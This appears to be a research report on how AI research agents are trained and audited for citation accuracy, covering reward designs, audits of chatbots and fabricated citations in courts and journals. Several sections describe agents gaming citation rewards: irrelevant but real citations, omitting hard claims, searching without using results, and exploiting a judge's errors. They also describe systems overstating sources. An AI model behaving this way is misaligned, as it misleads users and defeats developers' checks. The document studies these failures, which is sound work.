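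If about 75 percent of citations were supported, as Liu and colleagues found in early AI search systems, the experiment would need to check roughly 1,200 citations from each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. In practice it would need somewhat more, because citations in the same answer tend to be supported or unsupported together. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, since two runs with the same reward can produce models that cite differently.

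## Rewards that check the source, and what they miss

Developers can have a language model compare each citation with its source text during training and make the result part of the answer's score, instead of relying on raters to notice bad citations. In the checking game, this means that every answer gets a check and nobody has to decide whether checking is worth the effort. Systems trained this way have become better at citing, but some have learned to exploit gaps in the checks.

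### How DR Tulu scores citations

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small open research agent to write long answers with citations. Most of its reward came from criteria written for each question, such as whether the answer covered an important finding. A smaller part came from its citations. The agent's search tools return extracts with identifiers, and the agent attaches these identifiers to its claims. The scoring has five steps:

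1. Split the answer into claims and list the identifiers attached to each one.
2. Calculate *V*, the share of the cited identifiers that match an extract the agent really received. If the answer cites nothing, *V* is 0.
3. For each claim with a citation, have a judge rate how well the extracts support it. Full support gives a recall, *r*, of 1, partial support gives 0.5, and no support gives 0. The judge also decides whether the extracts are relevant, which gives a precision, *p*, of 1 or 0.
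4. For each claim without a citation, have the judge decide whether it needs one. If it does, *r* is 0, and otherwise *r* is 1. In both cases *p* is 1.
5. Combine the two numbers for each claim into *f* = 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0, and average *f* over all the claims.

The citation reward is then

0.6 × (average *f*) + 0.4 × *V*

Suppose an answer about Marlow Bay makes three claims. The first correctly cites the council's road safety review. The second is about the cost of the lamps but cites the report on burglary. The third needs a citation and has none.

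| Claim | *r* | *p* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupported citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average *f* is one third. Both identifiers are real, so *V* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.60. The next table shows how changes in the answer affect the reward.

| Change | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| The unsupported citation has an invented identifier | 0.40 |
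| The third claim also cites the burglary report | 0.60 |
| All three claims cite the burglary report | 0.40 |
| All the citations are removed | 0 |
| Three easy claims with supported citations are added | 0.80 |
| The second and third claims are deleted | 1.00 |

An answer whose citations are all real but irrelevant therefore scores 0.40 higher than the same answer without citations. Once an answer has a real citation, adding an irrelevant one to an unsourced claim does not lower the reward. Well-supported answers still score highest, but the reward also gives some credit for citations that only look like support.

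The last two rows show that the agent can also raise its score by adding claims that are easy to cite or leaving out those that are hard to cite. The criteria for each question limit this, because an answer loses points if it omits something important. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a similar mix of rewards, with a weight of 0.2 for citations and 0.5 for the question's criteria. If it scored the example in the same way, correcting both bad claims would add 0.08 to the total, and meeting one more of seven equally important criteria would add 0.07.

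### What happened when the reward was switched off

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on a set of 100 scientific questions rose from 65 to 91 percent, and its recall rose from 52 to 72 percent. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, precision rose from 84 to 92 percent and recall from 61 to 72 percent. The final tests of DR Tulu used a different judge from the one in training, so the gains were not specific to the training judge. However, the test judge also compared claims with the extracts DR Tulu's tools had returned, so DR Tulu's figures don't show that the full sources supported the claims.

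Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 training steps because their agent, DR Tulu, had stopped improving on it and the calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. Khan and Bhuyan had found no similar decline in agents trained only on correct answers. DR Tulu's decline comes from a single run in which the search tool sometimes failed, so the missing reward may not fully explain it.

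The decline was probably gradual. *DEEPRUBRIC* lists scores for two earlier versions of DR Tulu. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, precision fell from 90.6 to 88.6 percent and recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7 percent. With only 100 questions, changes this small could be noise.

Shao and colleagues also trained two copies of the agent from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy without it averaged slightly higher across four sets of questions, 61.2 to 60.6. They conclude that the citation reward did not cause the agent's overall gains. But both copies had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and the scores measure overall quality instead of citation accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent could have learned to cite well without it.

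They also mention that an agent can game it by copying retrieved text word for word, which ensures that its citations match. To discourage such tricks, Shao and colleagues had another model compare the agent's eight answers to each question during training and write new criteria, including penalties for any bad behavior it found. The reward can then penalize tricks that nobody anticipated, if the other model detects them.

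### When the question decides which claims count

An agent has less freedom to choose easy claims if the reward specifies in advance which claims need support. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that require a chain of facts, such as who designed the street lamps in a seaside town where collisions fell by 30 percent. Before training, a model splits each question into separate statements, in this case that collisions fell in the town and that a certain engineer designed its lamps.

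A statement counts only if the answer names the people and places involved, the cited pages support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements. The agent gets credit for these statements only if its final answer is correct, and this credit makes up at most 30 percent of its reward.

The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions.

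| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 28.7% |
| Correct final answer and supported statements | 36.6% |
| The same, but statements need not connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| The same as the second row, but wrong answers also get credit for supported statements | 27.1% |

When statements did not have to connect to the answer, the agent learned to find names that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. This is direct evidence that an agent can game a reward for supported claims. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, to stop an agent earning credit by citing everything it finds. Rewarding well-cited wrong answers was worse than not rewarding citations at all, perhaps because it taught the agent to accept wrong answers that were easy to document.

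They also counted supported statements in a larger model's answers to questions with about ten statements each. Before reinforcement learning, the model supported an average of 6.2 statements per question. This fell to 5.3 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and rose to 6.6 after training that also rewarded support. Part of the fall came from the model naming fewer people and places. But the supported share also fell, from 78 to 71 percent, among statements where the model had named everything. The rise is less surprising because the test counted what the training had rewarded.

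This approach works only when the question contains the facts to check. A request for a report on street lighting does not include the claims the report should make, so somebody would have to list them separately.

### Searching without using the results

A citation can pass these checks even if the system wrote the sentence from its weights and found the source afterwards.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a related problem they call *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use*. Developers often reward research agents for reaching the correct answer and for following a required format, including well-formed search calls. An agent can do both without basing its reasoning on the search results. A small component of DR Tulu's reward could encourage this, because it gives credit for up to three searches whether or not the agent uses the results.

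Ma and colleagues look for two signs of tool-call hacking. The first is an agent settling on one tool regardless of the question. When they trained DeepResearcher, an existing type of agent, with a wider choice of tools, it made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the tool that opens pages. This is weak evidence by itself, since the agent could still have been reading the search results.

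The second sign is that changing the results makes no difference to the agent's reasoning, which is closer to the definition. In one test, the researchers replaced the returned text with the word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information, while an agent trained with the researchers' own method treated the result as useless and tried another tool. The researchers report that this difference was consistent, but they give one example and no count.

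Their method makes the agent state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, which ones. The reward is the average of three parts:

- The *citation* part checks that these statements follow the format, are consistent, and refer to real results. It does not check support.
- The *sensitivity* part changes the evidence and measures how the agent responds.
- The *answer* part combines the correctness of the answer with a judge's rating of how well the cited evidence supports it. The judge's rating counts for more at first, and correctness counts for more as the agent improves.

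To calculate the sensitivity part, the researchers pick one search at random. If the agent called the results helpful, they replace the ones it cited with text on another subject. If the agent's probability of saying "helpful" then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it earns 0.7, but if the probability stays at 0.9, it earns nothing. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the researchers replace one of them with an invented extract that looks relevant, and the agent earns more the further its probability of saying "helpful" rises.

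The trained agent answered more questions correctly than DeepResearcher with the wider choice of tools on all seven general question sets, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and averaged 67 percent compared with 60 percent. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its scores less. On two sets of biomedical questions, it lost 1.7 and 0.4 points, while the original DeepResearcher lost 7.1 and 4.5 points.

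Some of this advantage may have come from an earlier stage in which the agent imitated examples written by GPT-5, but imitation alone averaged only 42 percent, so it can't explain the whole result. When Ma and colleagues changed the evidence for two searches per answer instead of one, training became steadier and the final score improved, which is the best sign that the sensitivity part of the reward helped. Training became unstable and often collapsed when they removed the judge's rating of support from the reward.

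These results show that the agent became better at answering questions, but they don't show how many of its citations were supported. The sensitivity part tests only whether the agent calls its results helpful. An agent could learn to recognize text on the wrong subject, which is easy, and still write its final answer from its weights. A stricter test would edit the Marlow Bay review to report a 3 percent fall in collisions instead of 30 percent, then check whether the answer changed too.

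The invented extracts may even do some harm. They have to look relevant but don't have to be true, so the agent earns a reward for being more easily persuaded by text that resembles evidence.

### Learning which paper to cite

A reward can also be set without relying on a judge's opinion. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, hid the citation in each one, and trained a small model to find the missing paper with a search tool. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the paper the passage had originally cited and 0 for anything else. It could choose only papers that its searches had returned, which ruled out invented ones.

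After training on 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 60 percent of new passages, up from 49 percent. It improved from 43 to 54 percent on biomedical passages, although it had trained only on computer science. Most of the gain came from better searches, which returned the right paper 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent.

Rewarding a good search directly did not help. When Choi and colleagues added a small bonus for any search that returned the right paper, the model trained on 350 passages reached only 52 percent. With 1,000 training passages, the bonus made no clear difference.

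This reward is harder to game than a judge's opinion, but it treats the original author's choice as correct. Reviewers checked 100 passages and found that the cited paper directly supported 68, partly supported 5, and only provided background for another 20. For 15 of the 100, a different paper would also have been a plausible choice. The reward therefore trains a model to cite as authors do, even when the cited paper isn't evidence for the claim, and gives no credit for an equally good alternative. Choi and colleagues treat checking whether the source supports the claim as a separate task.

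### Letting the judge open the source

The judges described above lack the full access to sources that Hou and colleagues recommended, because they receive only what the agent retrieved. DR Tulu's judge receives the cited extracts. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment receives everything the agent retrieved from the cited pages, but opening a page returns only its first 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,600 words. Page 14 of the Marlow Bay review would come well after that. The agent could find the passage by searching the page for "30 percent", but the judge might still not be given the text showing that collisions hardly changed on the other eleven streets.

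The agent therefore influences the evidence that the judge uses to assess it. If it never retrieves a qualification, the judge can't mark it down for leaving the qualification out. Such a reward could discourage an agent from reading further once it has found a passage that supports its claim.

A judge that opened each source could correct this, but it would have to do much more work. DR Tulu's training scores 256 answers at every step, and the finished agent gives about 36 citations per answer on scientific questions. If its answers during training had as many, the judge would have to check more than 9,000 citations per step, or about 6 million over 650 steps. Opening one randomly chosen source per answer would reduce the total to about 166,000. Rare checks could still be enough, as in the checking game, because a developer can set both how often they happen and the penalty during training.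 However, a score that depends on one citation would be noisier.

The judge can also be wrong about what it reads. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with a human reviewer on 164 statements, and the two agreed on 95 percent. But the statements came from ten attempts by a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show how the judge performs once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what the judge accepts. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes a test of general factual accuracy, rather than citations, in which researchers changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports. Its judge failed to score the original above the altered version for 6 percent of the reports when its criteria came from collected evidence, and for 13 percent when a model had written the criteria from the question and search results.

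Training can also teach an agent to exploit a judge's predictable errors, and Shao and colleagues may have seen this happen. A version of their agent trained without the imitation stage earned the highest reward in training but did much worse in later tests. They suspect it had learned to exploit the training judge, though the tests also used different criteria.

Some errors come from the judge's instructions. Shao and colleagues publish a prompt for checking claims in research reports that tells the judge to accept a source when only its title is available and the title suggests it is relevant. In a sample report from DR Tulu, one sentence claims that catalogues of gene variants emphasize the need for laboratory tests of certain mutations, and cites a page called "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". The page may support the claim, but its title describes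 only a list of variants on the right subject, and a judge following that instruction could accept the source from the title alone.

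## Audits of deployed systems: are the citations backed?

Developers seldom publish the rewards they use to train commercial chatbots, so outsiders mostly have to judge these products by their answers. An auditor asks a system questions, collects its citations and checks them against the sources. Audits from 2026 suggest that nearly all the links in current products lead to real pages. However, the links beside many claims don't support them, and the conclusions of research reports often go further than their sources allow.

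### Dead and invented links

Amani and colleagues tested the web addresses cited in the chat logs donated by users. Like Rao and colleagues, they used the Wayback Machine to tell dead pages from invented ones. They classed an address as unverifiable when they could not tell, for example because the site blocked automated visits.

| Platform | Cited addresses | Valid | Unverifiable | Dead | Invented |
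|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 86.1% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 5,668 | 88.0% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 88.2% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Grok | 1,950 | 91.7% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even these low rates of invention may be overestimates. Search results had supplied 3,190 of ChatGPT's 3,277 apparently invented addresses. A search engine is unlikely to list a page that never existed, so most of those 3,190 were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. ChatGPT seems to have made up the other 87, although some of the unverifiable addresses could be inventions too.

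The researchers also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models through their developer APIs. The rate of apparent fabrication was 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below 0.2 percent for GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.3. Open-weight models without search fabricated citations far more often in Naboulsi's study, so search has probably removed most of this problem.

### Support for individual claims

A citation can link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Amani and colleagues split a sample of answers into small claims and had a language model look for support in the pages that each system had cited or found. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the system. Other citations in the same answer supported many of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages that the system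 had found but not cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the system had found.

These figures mean that a reader who opens the link nearest a claim will often not find the claim there, even when the system had a good source for it. Some of the problem is therefore a failure to link claims to the right sources, which better software might fix without changing how the model reasons. The figures don't show that most citations are unsupported, because many claims may have had no citation directly after them.

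Claims supported by their citations tended to be more accurate. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the nearest citation supported them and 2.84 when nothing did. The pattern was the same on the other three platforms, though the difference for Claude was uncertain. Checking whether a citation supports a claim therefore helps readers judge the claim's accuracy, even if an unchecked citation is little help.

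### How to measure an overstated conclusion

Every sentence in a report can have a source while the report as a whole claims too much. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published a way to measure this kind of smoothing. They gave seven systems 125 questions that require combining many sources, drawn from four existing sets, and scored the reports in five steps:

1. A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges.
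2. For each conclusion, one model searches the full text of every cited source for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits the conclusion.
3. A model lists the different aspects of the conclusion that the sources discuss, such as cost or performance.
4. A model sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point appear together.
5. GPT-5, acting as the judge, decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

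| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more counts as material overstatement, and a score of 4 or more as severe.

One question was which of two ways of building models for both text and images was more promising. The first turns an image into a sequence of symbols, called tokens, which the model predicts one after another, as it does words. The second, called diffusion, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered that tokens appeared more promising and cited several papers, including one about Emu3, a token-based model.

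The search for supporting evidence found that Emu3 had beaten SDXL, a diffusion model, when people compared their images. The search for opposing evidence found a table in the same paper where Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test. Other papers in the collection found that diffusion models, or hybrids of diffusion and tokens, improved more with scale or needed less computing. The judge gave the conclusion a 4 because the sources showed that tokens were workable and improving, but not that they were better than diffusion. A reader who opened the Emu3 paper to check the citation could easily have found the favourable comparison and stopped there.

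The score doesn't depend on counting evidence for and against. Another report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training models to reason. The searches found 61 pieces of evidence in favour and 77 against, but the judge asked only for a caveat. Most of the objections were about the method's limits, and it could still become mainstream despite them.

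### How often systems overstated their sources

The table gives the range across the four sets of questions. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the others are commercial systems.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated | Cited links that the system opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0.2–2% |
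| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Even the best systems materially overstated more than a fifth of their main conclusions. Gemini Deep Research did much worse than the rest, at 85 to 93 percent. Well over half of those conclusions scored exactly 3, which means that the main point was defensible but lacked an important qualification. In one severe case, Gemini wrote that combining satellite positioning with other sensors "ensures" that a car cannot be misled by a forged signal, although the sources described ways such systems fail.

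The judge's scores are rough. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them, and gave the same score to 58 percent. The judge matched one researcher's scores on 56 percent. But this researcher agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates of overstatement could be noticeably lower, unless the judge missed a similar number elsewhere.

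The judge may also have exaggerated the gap between the best and worst systems. In the same sample, its average scores were 3.04 for Gemini and 1.71 for Luna, while the researcher's were 2.71 and 1.96. The ranking is more trustworthy because the researcher and two other automated judges, one from Google and one from Anthropic, also rated Luna best, DR Tulu next and Gemini worst. It therefore doesn't come from an OpenAI judge favouring an OpenAI system.

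### Reading the sources

Systems may overstate findings partly because they open few of the links they cite and rely on short extracts, which can leave out a paper's qualifications. Luna worked mostly from extracts, with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. In 45 of its 65 reports on the largest set of questions, it opened none of the pages it cited.

The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could not see how much text the models received without opening a page. Google's service reports no browsing steps. QUEST opened more of its cited links than any other system with a known rate, but a second model read the pages in its place and returned passages selected to match what QUEST was looking for. That selection could easily leave out contrary findings.

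To test whether reading would help, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. They varied whether each model received the full text of the documents it had originally cited and whether its instructions asked for caution. The cautious instructions told it to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger claim. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

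| Version of the report | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with cautious instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with cautious instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the overstatement. The new reports were longer than the originals and usually kept the same central message, so they did not improve by saying less. However, the instructions closely match what the judge penalizes, which gave these reports an advantage on this test that they might not have on another.

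Full documents also take more computation to process, which gives developers a reason to rely on extracts. In a related test, the cited documents came to about 117,000 tokens per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5.

### What the number of citations tells a reader

Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more. Gemini's reports drew on an average of 31 to 49 documents, depending on the question set, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna. Across the 28 combinations of system and question set, the rank correlation between the number of documents and overstatement was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Within a single system, it was only 0.03.

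The difference between systems is therefore weak evidence that citing more documents causes overstatement. The first correlation is based on only seven systems, and it is stronger because Gemini is at the extreme. Gemini also differs from Luna in its model, its search engine and the length of its reports. Someone who uses only one system can tell almost nothing from a long reference list about whether the conclusions are sound.

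Frequent citation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on each of 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages and told the chatbots to cite any sources they used.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
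|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cited least often but came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited in almost every answer and came fifth. The rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31, which was not significant (p = 0.54). With only six chatbots, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be significant, so the audit can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a user couldn't have picked the most accurate of these chatbots by how often they cited.

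The chatbots cited sources less often in Hindi, where search worked badly. They answered 79 percent of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. A missing citation may therefore be a useful warning in some cases.

Suzgun and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether the cited pages supported them. In about a third of the errors, the chatbot had found a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC report. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but English-language sources put it at 10 to 12 percent. A chatbot that gave the higher figure and cited an English source would have given a wrong answer that its citation supported.

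Users can try to get better sourcing by asking for it. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in June and July 2026. They asked 20 English-language questions about mental health, five times each, with and without the added instruction "List your Sources." With the instruction, ChatGPT's mean number of citations rose from 27.3 to 37.2, Perplexity's rose from 9.2 to 10.3, and Google's fell from 13.4 to 12.3.

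The rise for ChatGPT could easily be chance, since its link counts had a standard deviation of about 60 and the difference was 10 between two groups of 100 answers. A few answers with very many links pulled up its mean, while the median for all three products was between 10 and 12. Asking for sources hardly changed the kinds of websites the products cited.

Nguyen and colleagues noticed some odd citations, though they did not check whether the links worked or supported the answers. An answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise along with a dozen pages from the Mayo Clinic. Another, about diagnosing depression with the Hamilton scale, linked to tickets for the musical *Hamilton*. The search systems had apparently matched similar words. A reader would spot either mistake from the title, but only by looking through the list of citations.

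### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

An audit measures a finished product, which combines a model, a search engine, the developer's instructions and spending limits. If the product's citations support its claims poorly, the cause could be training the model on approval, but it could also be any of the other parts.

In the rewriting experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, Luna and Sonnet 5 could write much more faithful reports when they had the documents and suitable instructions, so limited ability explains only part of their overstatement. Sonnet 5 improved considerably from instructions alone. One would expect a model to overstate by default and improve when told not to if annotators had rewarded confident conclusions, but also if the original instructions had not asked for caveats, and they did not. Some questions also encouraged overstatement by asking which of two approaches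 was more promising, which would push any writer to choose one.

Legal restrictions also affect which sources chatbots cite. In the news audit, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never cited the BBC, although the questions came from its articles. The BBC blocks many AI companies' software from its website, so Suzgun and colleagues suggest that these systems may have been complying with its rules. A chatbot that cannot read the original report has to cite someone else's account of it, whatever its training rewarded.

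Audits can also miss problems in the search. Singha Roy and colleagues compare each conclusion with the sources the report cites, so a system that found only favourable studies could get a perfect score. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, address this by estimating whether the documents an agent reads lean the same way as the wider collection available to it. In the Marlow Bay example, a system might accurately summarize the council's review but never find three reviews from other towns where new lamps made no difference.

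The cited sources can also be unreliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the relevant passage, to the reliability of the source. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations from Search Arena, the public voting site, and found that AI search systems rarely cited low-quality news outlets. But the votes gave developers little incentive to maintain this, since the quality of the cited outlets was not significantly associated with which answer people preferred.

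Researchers often run audits through APIs because this is faster than typing questions into a chatbot. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a comparison in which OpenAI's API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than the same pages. The scores for Luna and Sol come from that API, so they may not apply exactly to ChatGPT.

### Changes since 2023

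AI systems have probably become much better at finding correct answers. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems with search answered about 60 percent of questions correctly on a news benchmark in 2022 and a little over 80 percent by 2024. The best chatbots in their own 2026 test reached about 95 percent, though that test used different questions, and accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

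Newer ChatGPT models also cite pages from their search results more reliably. In the logs that Amani and colleagues studied, 93 percent of the URLs cited by GPT-4o had appeared in its search results, as had 98.5 percent for GPT-5 and 99.9 percent for GPT-5.2. Some smaller or reasoning versions of the newer models scored lower, but generally a smaller share of the newer models' links could have been invented.

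It is less clear whether the sources now support the claims better. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that about one in four citations in AI search systems did not support its sentence. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. The later rate is lower, but the studies tested different products, and the first counted citations while the second counted claims.

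The start-up Oumi tested two versions of Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches based on a benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85 percent with Gemini 2 to 91 percent with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. These figures imply that the share of searches with a correct and fully supported answer fell from about 54 to 40 percent. Google said that the study had "serious holes".

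Oumi's 56 percent may be consistent with the one in nine that Petrova reports, because an answer counts as not fully supported if any part of it lacks support. If each claim had a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 56 percent of answers with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. It is less clear why support got worse. The newer model may have had more of the answers in its weights, and so answered correctly even when the search returned pages that didn't contain the answer. If so, the links became less useful for checking Google's summaries even as the summaries became more accurate.

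## Cases from courts and scholarly publishing, where false citations are penalised

In a lawsuit, the other side gains if a citation turns out to be false, and the judge can punish whoever filed it. Scholarly publishing has no such opponent, but anyone can use large databases to check whether a cited paper exists. Someone is therefore more likely to check a false citation in either setting than in a private chatbot answer.

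### From one brief to more than 2,000 decisions

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

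Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the database contained 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026. In most of them, a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that an AI system invented, usually a false citation. Lee reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

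Only some of the cases in the total involve a lawyer who was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database marked 116 of the lawyers' entries as involving a professional sanction. Where it gave a sum of money, which could be a fine or the other side's legal fees, the median was $3,000.

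### Who finds the errors

In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers pointed out the problem. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, three appeal judges noticed problems themselves when they first reviewed the briefs. They found over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, according to the court's opinion by Judge Bush (2026). Some of the cited cases did not exist, some did not contain the quoted words, and others never discussed the point in question. The judges ordered the two lawyers to provide copies of everything they had cited and explain how they had checked it. The lawyers replied that the order was void.

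The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for fake citations and ordered them together to pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees for the appeal (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026). The court held that lawyers must read and verify every citation, wherever it came from. It did not expressly find that AI was responsible.

The opinion also quotes an earlier ruling that AI is more likely to invent a case when few or no real ones support the point. If so, a reader who checks a citation and finds it fabricated learns something about the claim as well as the lawyer, because real support was probably hard to find.

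Opposing lawyers now have more reason to check each other's citations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a defendant who found the other side's explanation for its fictitious citations implausible and asked for sanctions. Courts sometimes award money to the people who find the errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. In a Massachusetts case described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a judge removed a lawyer from the case and awarded the other side up to $10,000 in costs.

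In the checking game, a larger penalty did not reduce the share *s* of unsupported answers, because readers responded by checking less. The share does fall if a reader who exposes an unsupported answer receives a reward *R*. Checking is then better than trusting when *s*(*L* + *R*) is more than *c*, so the equilibrium share falls from *c*/*L* to *c*/(*L* + *R*). With a checking cost *c* of 2 and a loss *L* of 20, a reward of 20 cuts the share from 10 to 5 percent. Opposing lawyers can have a large *R* even without a payment, since discrediting a brief may help them win.

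### Real cases cited for things they do not say

The non-profit Free Law Project has a free citation lookup tool for checking whether a US case exists. The developer version matches citations against more than 18 million in the project's collection. But Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool can't tell whether a case supports the point it is cited for, so somebody has to read the case carefully.

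In a February decision, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that errors in court filings are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that appeal contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, it claimed that an earlier court had reversed a sanction when that court had upheld it. A lookup tool would have found the earlier case and flagged nothing.

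The lawyer blamed summaries on free legal websites, so the judges searched those sites for the invented wording and didn't find it. They fined her $2,500. Investigating a single bad brief therefore took the court considerable effort, even after it had identified the errors.

A lawyer who is caught may also remove only the obvious part of an error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, the defendants took five days to identify fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he presumably knew about the risk. Vaquill reports that an Oregon court called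 a similar edit a coverup in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where somebody had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place.

### Fabricated references in papers

Researchers usually find fabricated references by having software search for each reference in academic databases, then checking the suspicious ones by hand. Three counts made this way each found that fabricated references were increasing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises one of them, a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The other two are *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which covers conferences on language processing, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers computing education.

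| Literature | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Language-processing papers with a fabricated reference | 20 (2024) | 275 (2025) |
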